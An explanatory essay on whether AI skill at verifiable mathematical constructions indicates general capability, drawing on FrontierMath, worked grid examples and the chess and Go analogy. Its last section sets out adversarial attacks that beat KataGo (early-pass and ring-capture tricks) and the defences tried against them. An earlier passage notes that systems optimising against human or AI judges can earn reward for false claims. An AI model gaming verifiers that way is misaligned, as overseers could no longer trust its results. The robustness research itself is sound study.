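# Does skill at verifiable mathematical constructions indicate general AI capability?

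## What a verifiable construction is, and what success might show

A verifiable construction is a mathematical object, such as a graph, a polynomial or a set of points, whose required properties a computer program can check. Finding such an object may take specialists years, and for many problems nobody has found one. AI systems have recently begun to solve open problems of this kind. People disagree about whether this indicates broad ability or a skill confined to such problems.

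A small example uses a 5 by 5 grid of points (a, b), whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 4. Arithmetic is modulo 5, so counting returns to 0 after 4, and 4 + 3 = 2. The task is to choose as many points as possible so that no three distinct chosen points x, y and z satisfy x + z = 2y. In ordinary geometry, that equation makes y the midpoint of x and z, so no chosen point may be the midpoint of two others. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of construction problems for AI models, uses this grid as an illustration and gives six points as the maximum.

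One set of six is (1,0), (4,0), (2,2), (3,2), (2,3) and (3,3). To check it, note that 2 × 3 = 6 = 1 modulo 5, so halving a number is the same as multiplying it by 3. Every pair of points therefore has exactly one midpoint: add the two points and multiply by 3. For (1,0) and (2,2) the sum is (3,2), three times that is (9,6), and modulo 5 this is (4,1), which is not in the set. Six points form fifteen pairs, and these are all their midpoints:

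| | (4,0) | (2,2) | (3,2) | (2,3) | (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,0) | (4,1) | (2,1) | (4,4) | (2,4) |
| (4,0) | | (3,1) | (1,1) | (3,4) | (1,4) |
| (2,2) | | | (0,2) | (2,0) | (0,0) |
| (3,2) | | | | (0,0) | (3,0) |
| (2,3) | | | | | (0,3) |

None of the fifteen belongs to the set, so the set is valid. Adding (0,0) would make it invalid, since (0,0) is the midpoint of (1,0) and (4,0).

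The 25 points have 2²⁵ subsets, about 34 million, and a computer can go through them all. With three coordinates instead of two, there are 125 points and about 4 × 10³⁷ subsets. With six, there are 15,625 points, and the number of subsets has 4,704 digits. The work of checking a single set grows far more slowly. The published frontier, meaning the best construction in the mathematical literature, has 649 points in six dimensions. These make 210,276 pairs, and a laptop can compute that many midpoints and look each one up in well under a second. Zhang's baseline, the better of a standard construction and a ten-second computer search, reaches only 360. The true maximum lies somewhere between 649 and 7,497, the proven upper limit, but nobody knows where.

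### Finding and checking

The program that runs the midpoint test is a verifier, which decides whether a submitted object has the required properties and sometimes also measures how good the object is. Zhang's verifiers do both. A valid set scores its size divided by the reference size, so five points on the small grid score 5/6, and an invalid set scores zero. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a verifier. Its acceptances must track the truth, running it must take far less work than producing a candidate, and a system trained against it must not be able to earn reward systematically for false claims. The paper finds such verifiers only in formally grounded domains, such as formal proof checking, program execution and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges fail the last condition once a system optimises hard enough against them. The midpoint test meets all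 three conditions, and persuasive prose around an invalid set cannot change its result.

Verification can take little computation even when the object is too large to write out. One model in Zhang's tests submitted a code, which is a collection of strings that a receiver can tell apart from one another despite noise. The code had 1,384,128,720,100 strings, and the model described it as a product of small pieces, one type with 343 strings and another with 10. The verifier checked the pieces and relied on a known theorem that joining valid pieces in this way gives a valid whole.

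The generator-verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it. Computer scientists connect it with the classes P and NP. Roughly, NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in reasonable time, and P contains those it can also solve in reasonable time. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. For AI systems, checking is not always easier. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses a test that found no gap on factual questions, and other work in which models seemed better at producing answers than at checking them. Constructions have the gap because people choose problems whose answers are harder to find than to check.

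A language model can learn to check a construction without being able to find one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that models trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point once, learned to verify them accurately but still could not produce them.

A verifier can also guide a search. Hill-climbing means improving a candidate by repeated small changes and keeping those that raise a measured score. On the 5 by 5 grid, a program could start with no points and add any point that creates no forbidden triple, but it can get stuck early. The points (0,0), (1,1), (2,4), (3,4) and (4,1) form a valid set, and each of the other twenty points would complete a forbidden triple with two of them. A program that only adds points would stop at these five. To reach six, it has to remove some of them or start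 with a better plan for placing points.

Developers can also hill-climb on a whole AI system by adjusting it and keeping whatever raises its score. Reinforcement learning scores a system's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and a verifier can provide the scores it needs. Wei concludes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. If he is right, constructions should be among the first hard problems that AI solves, whether or not its other abilities improve.

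A program that only hill-climbs over sets of points is a narrow system, meaning it is strong at one kind of task and has little or no ability outside it. General capability is competence over a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't specially built or trained for. A general-purpose model, meaning a language model made for many tasks, might solve the grid problem by reasoning about it or by writing and running the hill-climbing program. The submitted set would look the same whether it came from the narrow system or from either of the model's methods.

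### Constructions, numbers and proofs

A mathematical question can ask for a value or for an object that attains it. Someone asked for the size of the largest valid set on the small grid could guess "six" and be correct, but listing six points that form a valid set takes more work. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants fill an n by n board with the numbers from 1 to n². An "uphill path" starts at a cell whose number is smaller than all its neighbours' and moves through adjacent cells in increasing order. Another benchmark accepts the formula for the smallest possible number of such paths, 2n(n − 1) + 1, as the full answer. *MATHCONSTRUCT* instead requires a board that attains this minimum, so for n = 4 the model has to arrange the numbers 1 to 16 to give exactly 25 uphill paths. Balunović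 and colleagues consider this significantly harder.

The benchmark's formal definition applies to verifiable constructions in general. A construction problem has three parts: a statement P, parameters θ that fill in its blanks, and a verification function V that takes any object and returns 1 if it satisfies the conditions, and is therefore a solution, or 0 if it does not. In the grid example, θ would hold the number of dimensions and the number of points wanted. Changing θ gives a new problem of the same kind, and testing a model on several variations can show whether it knows a general method or remembered or guessed a single case.

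A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical language that other mathematicians must read and judge. A formal proof states every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check that each step follows. Formal proofs can settle claims that no single object could settle, but they take a lot of work to produce. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares a written and a formal proof of the same result. An OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can recur among points in the plane, in an 18-page written proof. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from first principles a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. Much AI mathematics is still announced without such a check. When OpenAI announced solutions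 to at least 372 long-standing problems in October 2026, only 127 came with machine-checkable code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

In a verifiable construction, the object itself serves as most of the proof. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. After one appeared on X, Nechita (2026) reported in *New Hadamard matrices* that some colleagues were annoyed at a form of mathematics in which the post more or less is the mathematical object. Anyone can check the matrix by testing its 222,778 pairs of rows, without knowing how it was found. This makes scoring easy, but it also means that a correct object carries little information about the thinking behind it.

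### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI has built a benchmark around such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The pilot of early 2026 had 14 problems, all of which professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the expansion to 50 at the end of July. In *FrontierMath*, the post that launched the pilot, Epoch AI says it hopes to track "research taste", the ability to choose the right direction and notice the right patterns. It suggests that AI systems which solve such problems might be moving toward superhuman research taste in general, but adds that mathematics, like chess or Go, may turn out to be unusually easy for AI.

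Each problem has its own verifier, and some verifiers test an object directly. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose Galois group, the group of symmetries among its roots, is the Mathieu group M₂₃. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* requires the model to return the polynomial as a line of text that a computer algebra program can read, with every coefficient under 100 digits. The warm-up version uses the group M₂₂, for which mathematicians already have polynomials, so it tests whether a model has understood the instructions. Epoch's contributor judged that five to ten mathematicians had made a serious attempt at the full problem and that an expert might need three to twelve months. Huang, Jackson and colleagues have since produced such a polynomial in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*.

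Other problems require a construction for every positive integer, and no program can test infinitely many cases. For these, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on a challenge set of integers that have no known construction and are too large for plain search. A third group relies on strong numerical evidence. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the example of factoring very large integers within a time limit, which experts believe is impossible without a general breakthrough. Passing would be impressive but would not prove that the method always works.

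Epoch and an editorial board of three mathematicians sort the problems into four tiers of notability. The launch post showed one problem from each:

| Tier | What places a problem there | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Posed at least ten years ago; at least two independent teams have worked on it; no large research programme gives it priority | Graphs that prove a lower bound on a Ramsey number, the size at which a network cannot avoid a given pattern |
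| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with this as their median output; little interest outside the subfield | A family of algebraic surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution | The M₂₃ polynomial |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know; a candidate for the best results of the year | An algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing can untie a given knot |

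Epoch AI withdrew two of these four problems, the surfaces and the knot algorithm, in July 2026 because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Even an exact verifier can test something slightly different from what the mathematicians wanted, and this is more likely for elaborate problems than for a list of grid points.

The format has a second limit. Finding a valid set of six points on the small grid doesn't prove that seven are impossible. A computer can settle this by checking all 480,700 choices of seven points, but in six dimensions there are far too many choices to check, and only a mathematical argument could show that no valid set has 650 points. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, asks how you know whether you have looked hard enough. Sometimes there is a short certificate that no solution exists, but this isn't guaranteed.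 Epoch's verifiers can therefore accept an object but not a claim that none exists. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Dan Romik, a member of the editorial board, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Disproving it would meet the benchmark's verifiability requirement, but proving it would not.

A model's failure to solve one of these problems is hard to interpret, because the problem may have no solution that a verifier could accept. The object may not exist, or it may be too big to check. Epoch AI guesses that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no acceptable solution for one of these reasons.

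### Three claims inside "correlates"

Epoch AI expects progress on its separate benchmark of Lean proofs to be "at least somewhat correlated with general math capabilities progress", but concedes that the inference is not airtight. When people extend this inference from mathematics to general ability, "correlated" can mean any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The correlation claim is about a group of models: those that score higher on constructions also score higher elsewhere. The diagnostic claim is about a single system: if it excels at constructions, it is probably general. The transfer claim is about training, and holds that training a system for constructions produces general ability. (Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.)

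These can differ, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each system in the example gets two marks out of 100, one for constructions and one for all other work.

Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 90 on constructions and 5, 8 and 11 on other tasks. The two sets of scores rise together almost perfectly, so the correlation claim holds. But the model that scores 90 on constructions is still poor at everything else. If further training on constructions raises the weakest model's construction score from 20 to 60 while its score on other tasks remains at 5, there is no transfer either.

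Now suppose the three systems score 10, 50 and 90 on constructions and 80, 20 and 80 on other tasks. The only system that excels at constructions is also general, as the diagnostic claim requires. The correlation is zero, because the system that is worst at constructions does as well on other tasks as the one that is best. Extra training could again raise the middle system's construction score from 50 to 70 without changing its other score.

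As an example of transfer alone, suppose that training on constructions raises one model's score from 40 to 90 on constructions and from 20 to 30 on other work. The training has improved the model's other work, but a score of 30 is far from general capability. If the only other model scores 10 on constructions and 80 on other work, then the model that is better at constructions is worse at other work.

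Testing the correlation claim requires scores from many models on both kinds of work. FrontierMath: Open Problems cannot supply the construction scores, because Epoch AI retires solved problems and reports no percentage for individual systems, but a graded benchmark such as Zhang's can. The diagnostic claim depends heavily on which systems are in the pool. If half of the systems that excel are purpose-built search programs, a system that excels has an even chance of being general. An observer who already knows that a system is a general-purpose model has much of the answer before the system submits anything. Transfer is the hardest of the three claims to establish from outside a laboratory, because it requires comparing the same model with and without the construction training. Wei's law cannot replace that comparison, because it covers only the task used in training.

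## The case that success would indicate general capability

A solved construction problem leaves behind an object and little else. To learn anything about the solver, one has to work back from the object to the abilities needed to find it. The strongest argument of this kind has four premises:

1. The problems are open and experts have tried them, so the solver can't have recalled the answer.
2. Blind search would take far too long, so the solver must have chosen promising directions.
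3. The problems come from many fields, so no single trick can explain success across them.
4. Other research also depends on choosing promising directions.

If all four hold, a system that solves many of these problems should be good at research in general. Epoch AI relies on this reasoning in hoping to track "research taste". It writes that systems that solve problems which have resisted significant human effort "might be moving toward superhuman research taste in general", though this is "by no means a guarantee". It notes that mathematics may be unusually easy for AI, and that the systems may find solutions that mathematicians consider inelegant.

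### Could the answer come from memory?

Epoch AI asked the contributors to its pilot how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, and their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. It also asked how long the best-placed mathematician would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving it. The contributors' guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and they warned that these might be no better than noise. The first of these problems that AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to settle it then and in several later attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

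A system cannot recall a finished solution to a problem that nobody has solved. For Epoch AI's (2026) separate benchmark of Lean proofs, the dates are also evidence against recall, because all the solutions appeared after June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it has tested. Partial recall is harder to exclude, because an existing result that the mathematicians who tried the problem didn't know about may already provide most of the solution. Epoch AI said in advance that a solution resting on such a result would be much weaker evidence of advancing capabilities. It does not discount solutions that adapt known results in new ways, since much human research does the same.

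Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, explained in a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI why even a hard problem may test something different in a model than in a person. A person with limited knowledge has to guess that some intermediate fact is true, then prove it or look it up. A model that has memorised the literature can recall the fact, so it needs much less reasoning to reach the same answer. Greg Burnham of Epoch, who interviewed Litt, had data consistent with this. Each problem in the original FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems with known answers, has ratings for the background knowledge, length of working and creativity it requires. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for background or working, but the creativity rating made no difference to its scores. Burnham said that GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. These are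 2025 models, and the problems were not open ones, but the result is a reason not to interpret a model's score as one would a person's.

Dan Romik, a member of Epoch AI's editorial board, writes in a commentary for Epoch that the benchmark's problems being unsolved is a "strong, honest signal" of their difficulty. He argues that solving any of them would credibly show that an AI can reason as well as professional research mathematicians, and potentially better. But he adds that solving even the hardest ones would not mean that AI had surpassed people in mathematical research overall, because the benchmark doesn't measure all the reasoning skills mathematicians use and favours finding counterexamples over proving that every object has some property.

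Within that limit, "any success" still seems too strong. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who sits on the same board, notes that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and learned this only when someone found a short, elegant proof. Litt, the board's third member, told Epoch AI that for many constructions the state of the art is a naive search that someone ran on a laptop over a weekend. Whoever beats it has "tried one thing rather than zero things". A problem's open status is evidence of difficulty only to the extent that people have worked on it, so solving a problem after fifty serious attempts by others supports Romik's claim far better than solving one after two.

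### Taste or patience

Blind search cannot solve at least some of the problems. Epoch AI considered the M₂₃ polynomial beyond any known technique, including highly optimised large-scale search. In Epoch's first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-up versions, but they showed poor taste on the open problems. They sometimes persisted with optimisation where a conceptual approach was probably necessary, and sometimes recognised that the problem was open and gave up. Epoch can't rule out brute force for every problem, though, because few have been attempted with industrial-scale computing, and a company could run a search designed by its model on a supercomputer for a month.

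A model could also succeed by trying a great many sensible ideas, which falls between blind search and good taste. The unit distance problem is the best-documented case for telling these explanations apart. Its solution is a construction, but it needed a written proof because it consists of an infinite family of point sets. OpenAI solicited a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, from nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), several of whom discuss how the model could have succeeded where people had failed.

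Bloom says that a human discoverer would have had to be a good mathematician, spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's own construction to other number systems, and know enough of a specialised part of number theory to see that existing results would complete the disproof. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the experts who wrote the paper would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them to look for one. On both accounts, the rare step was deciding to look there, which is what "taste" is supposed to mean.

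But the model may have had little to lose by that decision. Arul Shankar read its reasoning and found mostly attempts to build a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many areas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. He infers that the model had some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. Only the intuition counts as taste in Epoch's sense. A predisposition to attempt constructions would help on every problem whose answer is a construction but waste time on the rest. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, suggests that AI systems may be able to play for longer "in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

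In the same paper, Tim Gowers suggests a rough way to measure the difference. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof from a sequence of hints, encoded as k bits, followed by t units of work. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possible sequences, so Gowers measures difficulty by something like 2ᵏ + t. Ten bits give 1,024 sequences, which a system could try one by one. Forty bits give about a trillion, so a system would need some idea of which ones to try. Gowers suspects that the unit distance construction needs a fairly short sequence, starting with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". He thinks the proof of a related result by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need quite a bit more. He calls this wild speculation. He also saw no obvious sign in the model's reasoning that it explores possible hints less efficiently than people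 do.

If Gowers is right about the length, the result is weaker evidence of taste than the problem's fame suggests. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics and has a strong incentive to present it well, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

Sometimes a person supplies the mathematical taste behind a solution. In September 2026 Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label after several problems were solved by people who directed an AI system and probably couldn't have solved them alone. Its own tests avoid this difficulty, since the model works unaided. The model gets four attempts at each problem, with a limit of a million output tokens per attempt and access to Python, a command line and web search. The token limit restricts how much the model can write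 but not how many candidates its programs can test, so even an unaided success could depend a good deal on automated search.

### How much the range of fields adds

The pilot leaned toward combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch AI had found the most problems that a program could check. Litt says some areas of algebraic geometry have no questions of this form. Because a program can check every problem in the benchmark, a system could use the same method in every field, proposing objects, testing them and revising them. Epoch concedes that AI may be uniquely suited to problems with automatic checks, in which case progress on them might not generalise even to other mathematics. Bloom similarly says that solving every problem would mean AI had reached or passed the frontier in many areas, but only "for a certain type of question".

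Results outside the benchmark are better evidence of breadth. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports results from an internal version of one model, Astra, on sphere packing, error-correcting codes, group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and several other subjects. All the problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Some of the results are upper bounds or general theorems, which a search for objects could not have produced.

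OpenAI selected these ten and doesn't say how many problems it tried. A system that solves 2% of the problems in every field would produce ten successes from a list of 500, and they would look just as diverse as those of a system that solves most of what it attempts. Wood similarly points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Epoch's benchmark is better in this respect because Epoch published the problems before anyone had solved them, so readers can see the failures too.

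### From mathematics to other research

The argument depends most on its premise about other research. Someone could grant that the problems are hard, that solving them takes taste and that the taste extends to every branch of mathematics, and still conclude only that the system is an excellent mathematician. No result on the benchmark can establish that premise, because all of the benchmark's problems are mathematical.

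After the unit distance result, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "those capabilities matter beyond mathematics". It meant keeping a complicated argument coherent, connecting distant areas of knowledge and producing work that survives expert scrutiny, which it considers useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. OpenAI sells the models, so it is partly describing its own product. The general point is plausible, since a chemist also needs arguments that hold together. But OpenAI calls mathematics a clear testbed for reasoning because its problems are precise and its proofs can be checked, and much other research lacks these advantages. OpenAI also stresses that the solver was a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics. If so, OpenAI already knew the model was general before this result.

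Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, which also sells such models, argues instead that "many aspects of science are a combination of engineering plus mathematics", in remarks quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). He expects that within twelve months models "could be once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields". On this view, progress in mathematics would help other sciences because they use it, even if research taste did not carry over. It would help most in fields held back by mathematics, but his quoted remarks include no evidence that this is the usual situation.

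"Taste" also has a wider meaning outside Epoch's argument. The signs of research taste that Litt would look for include asking a question and conjecturing some new phenomenon. In a benchmark problem the question is already chosen, so construction problems don't test the ability to choose one, which a biologist needs when deciding what to study next.

### Litt's common-cause argument

Litt links mathematics to general ability in another way, which doesn't require taste to carry over between fields. He told Epoch AI that he doesn't think "there's anything special about math". Models could not yet do tasks that take a person six months, which he considered the biggest obstacle to automating anything, including high-quality mathematical research. Other work also requires people to be creative, learn new things and adapt to new techniques. He suspects that models will become very good at mathematical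 research once developers overcome these problems, and that they more or less have to overcome them first. He had made a similar argument in a July 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), listing long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the shared obstacles.

On this view, strong mathematical research and strong performance elsewhere would appear together because they have a common cause. The argument would fail if mathematics required something that other work doesn't, which Litt considers very unlikely. It would also fail if mathematics could do without something other work needs, and Litt allows that this might be true of creativity and long effort. In that case, mathematics could advance ahead of other fields.

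Litt's expectations for AI in mathematics have since risen sharply. In March 2025 he bet, at 3:1 odds, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose. If AI faces the same main obstacles in mathematics and in other work, he should expect those obstacles to weaken in other work too.

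Constructions fit this argument less well than research papers do. Success at them is evidence of general ability only if the system had to overcome the shared obstacle of sustained work, and a problem that would take a person months may not require that of a machine. Axios reported that an unreleased version of Claude improved a decades-old result related to the Riemann hypothesis in a day and a half, using about 60 subagents and 31 million output tokens. It may have compressed months of human work into that time, which would support the argument. But if it found a route that never required such long effort, its success is little evidence that it could manage a six-month project of another kind.

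Litt does not extend the argument to constructions. When Burnham asked what it would mean for AI to solve every problem in the benchmark, Litt said that it would be "epochal", but that it is "an open question how much that correlates with broader capability". Constructions provide a clear reward signal, so a developer could train a model specifically to find them. Litt did not know whether the gains would extend even to proofs.

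He also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a high score could reveal. Even within mathematical research, he calls it "an exceedingly high-dimensional thing". He thinks some mathematicians are far better than he is overall but probably could not have proved his theorems in the same time, because they think differently. Fields could still share obstacles, and removing one could improve a model's work in every field while leaving it much stronger in some than in others. Litt saw such differences within mathematics in January 2026, when he judged the models better than himself at proving inequalities but "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory.

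## The case from chess and Go that the skill could be narrow

Chess was once seen much as hard mathematics is now. It took people years to master and seemed to require foresight, judgement and imagination, so a machine that played it well seemed likely to be intelligent in other ways too. But the machine that eventually beat the world champion could only play chess. People who doubt that skill at verifiable constructions indicates general capability often cite this example.

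### What chess was supposed to show

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, said in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They acknowledged that someone might instead find a very effective trick that was as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. People could then build a machine that played well and learn nothing about the mind from it, but the three saw no such trick in prospect. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

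Douglas Hofstadter made the opposite forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), but he also thought that beating everyone at chess would require general intelligence. He expected that no program that only played chess would ever do it. Programs that could beat everyone would be "programs of general intelligence" and "just as temperamental as people", and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

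IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in May 1997. After an earlier match, which Kasparov won, the computer scientist Ernest Davis described the machine's limits in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. It couldn't answer questions about whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". The Chess Programming Wiki quotes part of an explanation by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that chess programs rely on the limited effective branching of the tree of moves. Few replies at each turn are worth following, so a fast enough computer can look far ahead and do without most of what a human player understands.

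Deep Blue excelled at chess but had no general intelligence, so it is a counterexample to the claim that skill at chess indicates it. Hofstadter later said, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" The mistake was to apply to machines an inference drawn from people. A person becomes a grandmaster using the same memory and planning they use for everything else, while a program needs only what chess requires. *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1973) called the game "an excellent model environment" for psychology, comparable to the fruit fly in genetics. But a winning program can serve that purpose only if it plays the way people do, and the rules of chess reward winning by any method.

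### How AlphaZero learns

Go took computers longer to master than chess. A player has roughly 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, and looking ahead through all of them isn't feasible. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its successor AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in 2018, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone.

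KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns in much the same way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the cycle:

1. The program plays both sides of a game. Its neural network starts with random settings, so the first games are close to random.
2. At each position the network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
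3. A tree search uses those outputs to explore what might follow, one position at a time, and the program picks its move from the results.
4. After the game, the program retrains the network to predict what the search preferred and who actually won. Then it plays again.

Step 3 has to divide limited effort between moves that look good and moves that the search has hardly examined. In a simplified version of the usual rule, each move gets the score Q + P × √N / (1 + n), and the search follows the move with the highest score. Q is the average estimated chance of winning in the positions examined after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has followed it, and N is the total for all moves. With invented numbers and N = 16:

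| Move | P | n | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.1 × 4/3 = 0.43 |

The search follows B next, although the network preferred A. Suppose that after 100 visits it has followed A 20 times, B 70 times and C 10 times. The program will probably play B, and retraining pushes the network's probabilities for this position from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The network now starts with a better guess, so the next search can spend its effort further ahead. Repeated over enough games, this takes the program from random moves to superhuman play without a single human game as an example. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, according to Varoquaux (2025), in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*

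DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games. The learning procedure was general across board games, but the network that had mastered chess could not play Go.

### What a construction problem shares with a game

Four things make this cycle work. The rules are exact, so a program can always determine which moves are legal. Simulating a game takes only computing time, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. The score is unambiguous, and the program can practise on an unlimited number of games. Varoquaux argues that learning through millions of trials depends on rapid experiments, and that progress is possible in both Go and mathematics because it is easy to verify whether one has "won". In February 2025 he thought this might lead to superintelligence in mathematics while general superintelligence remained far off.

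Construction problems match some of these conditions better than others:

| | Go | A construction problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact | Exact: a definition of a valid object |
| Cost of a trial | Computing time only | Computing time only |
| Score | Win or loss | Valid or invalid, sometimes with a measure of quality |
| Opponent | A copy of the program, always of equal strength | None |
| Early feedback | Even the first random games have a winner | Often none: every attempt may fail |
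| Practice | The same game, millions of times | A different problem each time |

Having an opponent helps a Go program learn. The program gets no reward during a game either, only the result at the end. But because it plays a copy of itself, each side wins about half the time, so the results are informative from the first day of training. The opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the difficulty matched to the program's skill.

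The search for a polynomial with Galois group M₂₃, described earlier, had nothing like this. A pass-or-fail verifier rejects a nearly correct polynomial the same way it rejects a random one, so its rejections don't show which attempt was closest. Grid problems are more like games because a valid set of 640 points scores higher than one of 600, although hill-climbing on that score can get stuck. Programs built to search for constructions, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, depend on graded scores like this.

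The larger difference is the variety of problems. AlphaZero's ten-millionth game was the same task as its first. Once someone finds the M₂₃ polynomial, that problem is finished, and the polynomial doesn't directly help with finding a Ramsey graph. Developers can create practice problems by changing a problem's parameters or using cases with known answers, but the solver still has to apply something it learned from them to the open problem. A single system that solves many unrelated constructions has done something AlphaZero never did. If developers instead build a new search program for each problem, they are doing what DeepMind did with its three networks, and the list of solved problems is evidence of the range of the developers' procedure more than of any one solver's range.

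### Amateurs' tricks against superhuman programs

Go programs also turned out to be narrower than anyone had realised, with weaknesses within Go itself. Wang and colleagues trained other programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. An adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

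A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training that took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. With a rule against passing too early, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this adversary.

So the researchers trained another attack, which lures KataGo into forming a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware,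 the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs beat the adversary, although it beats a program that beats professionals. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

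KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

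| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift": KataGo needlessly gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
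| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

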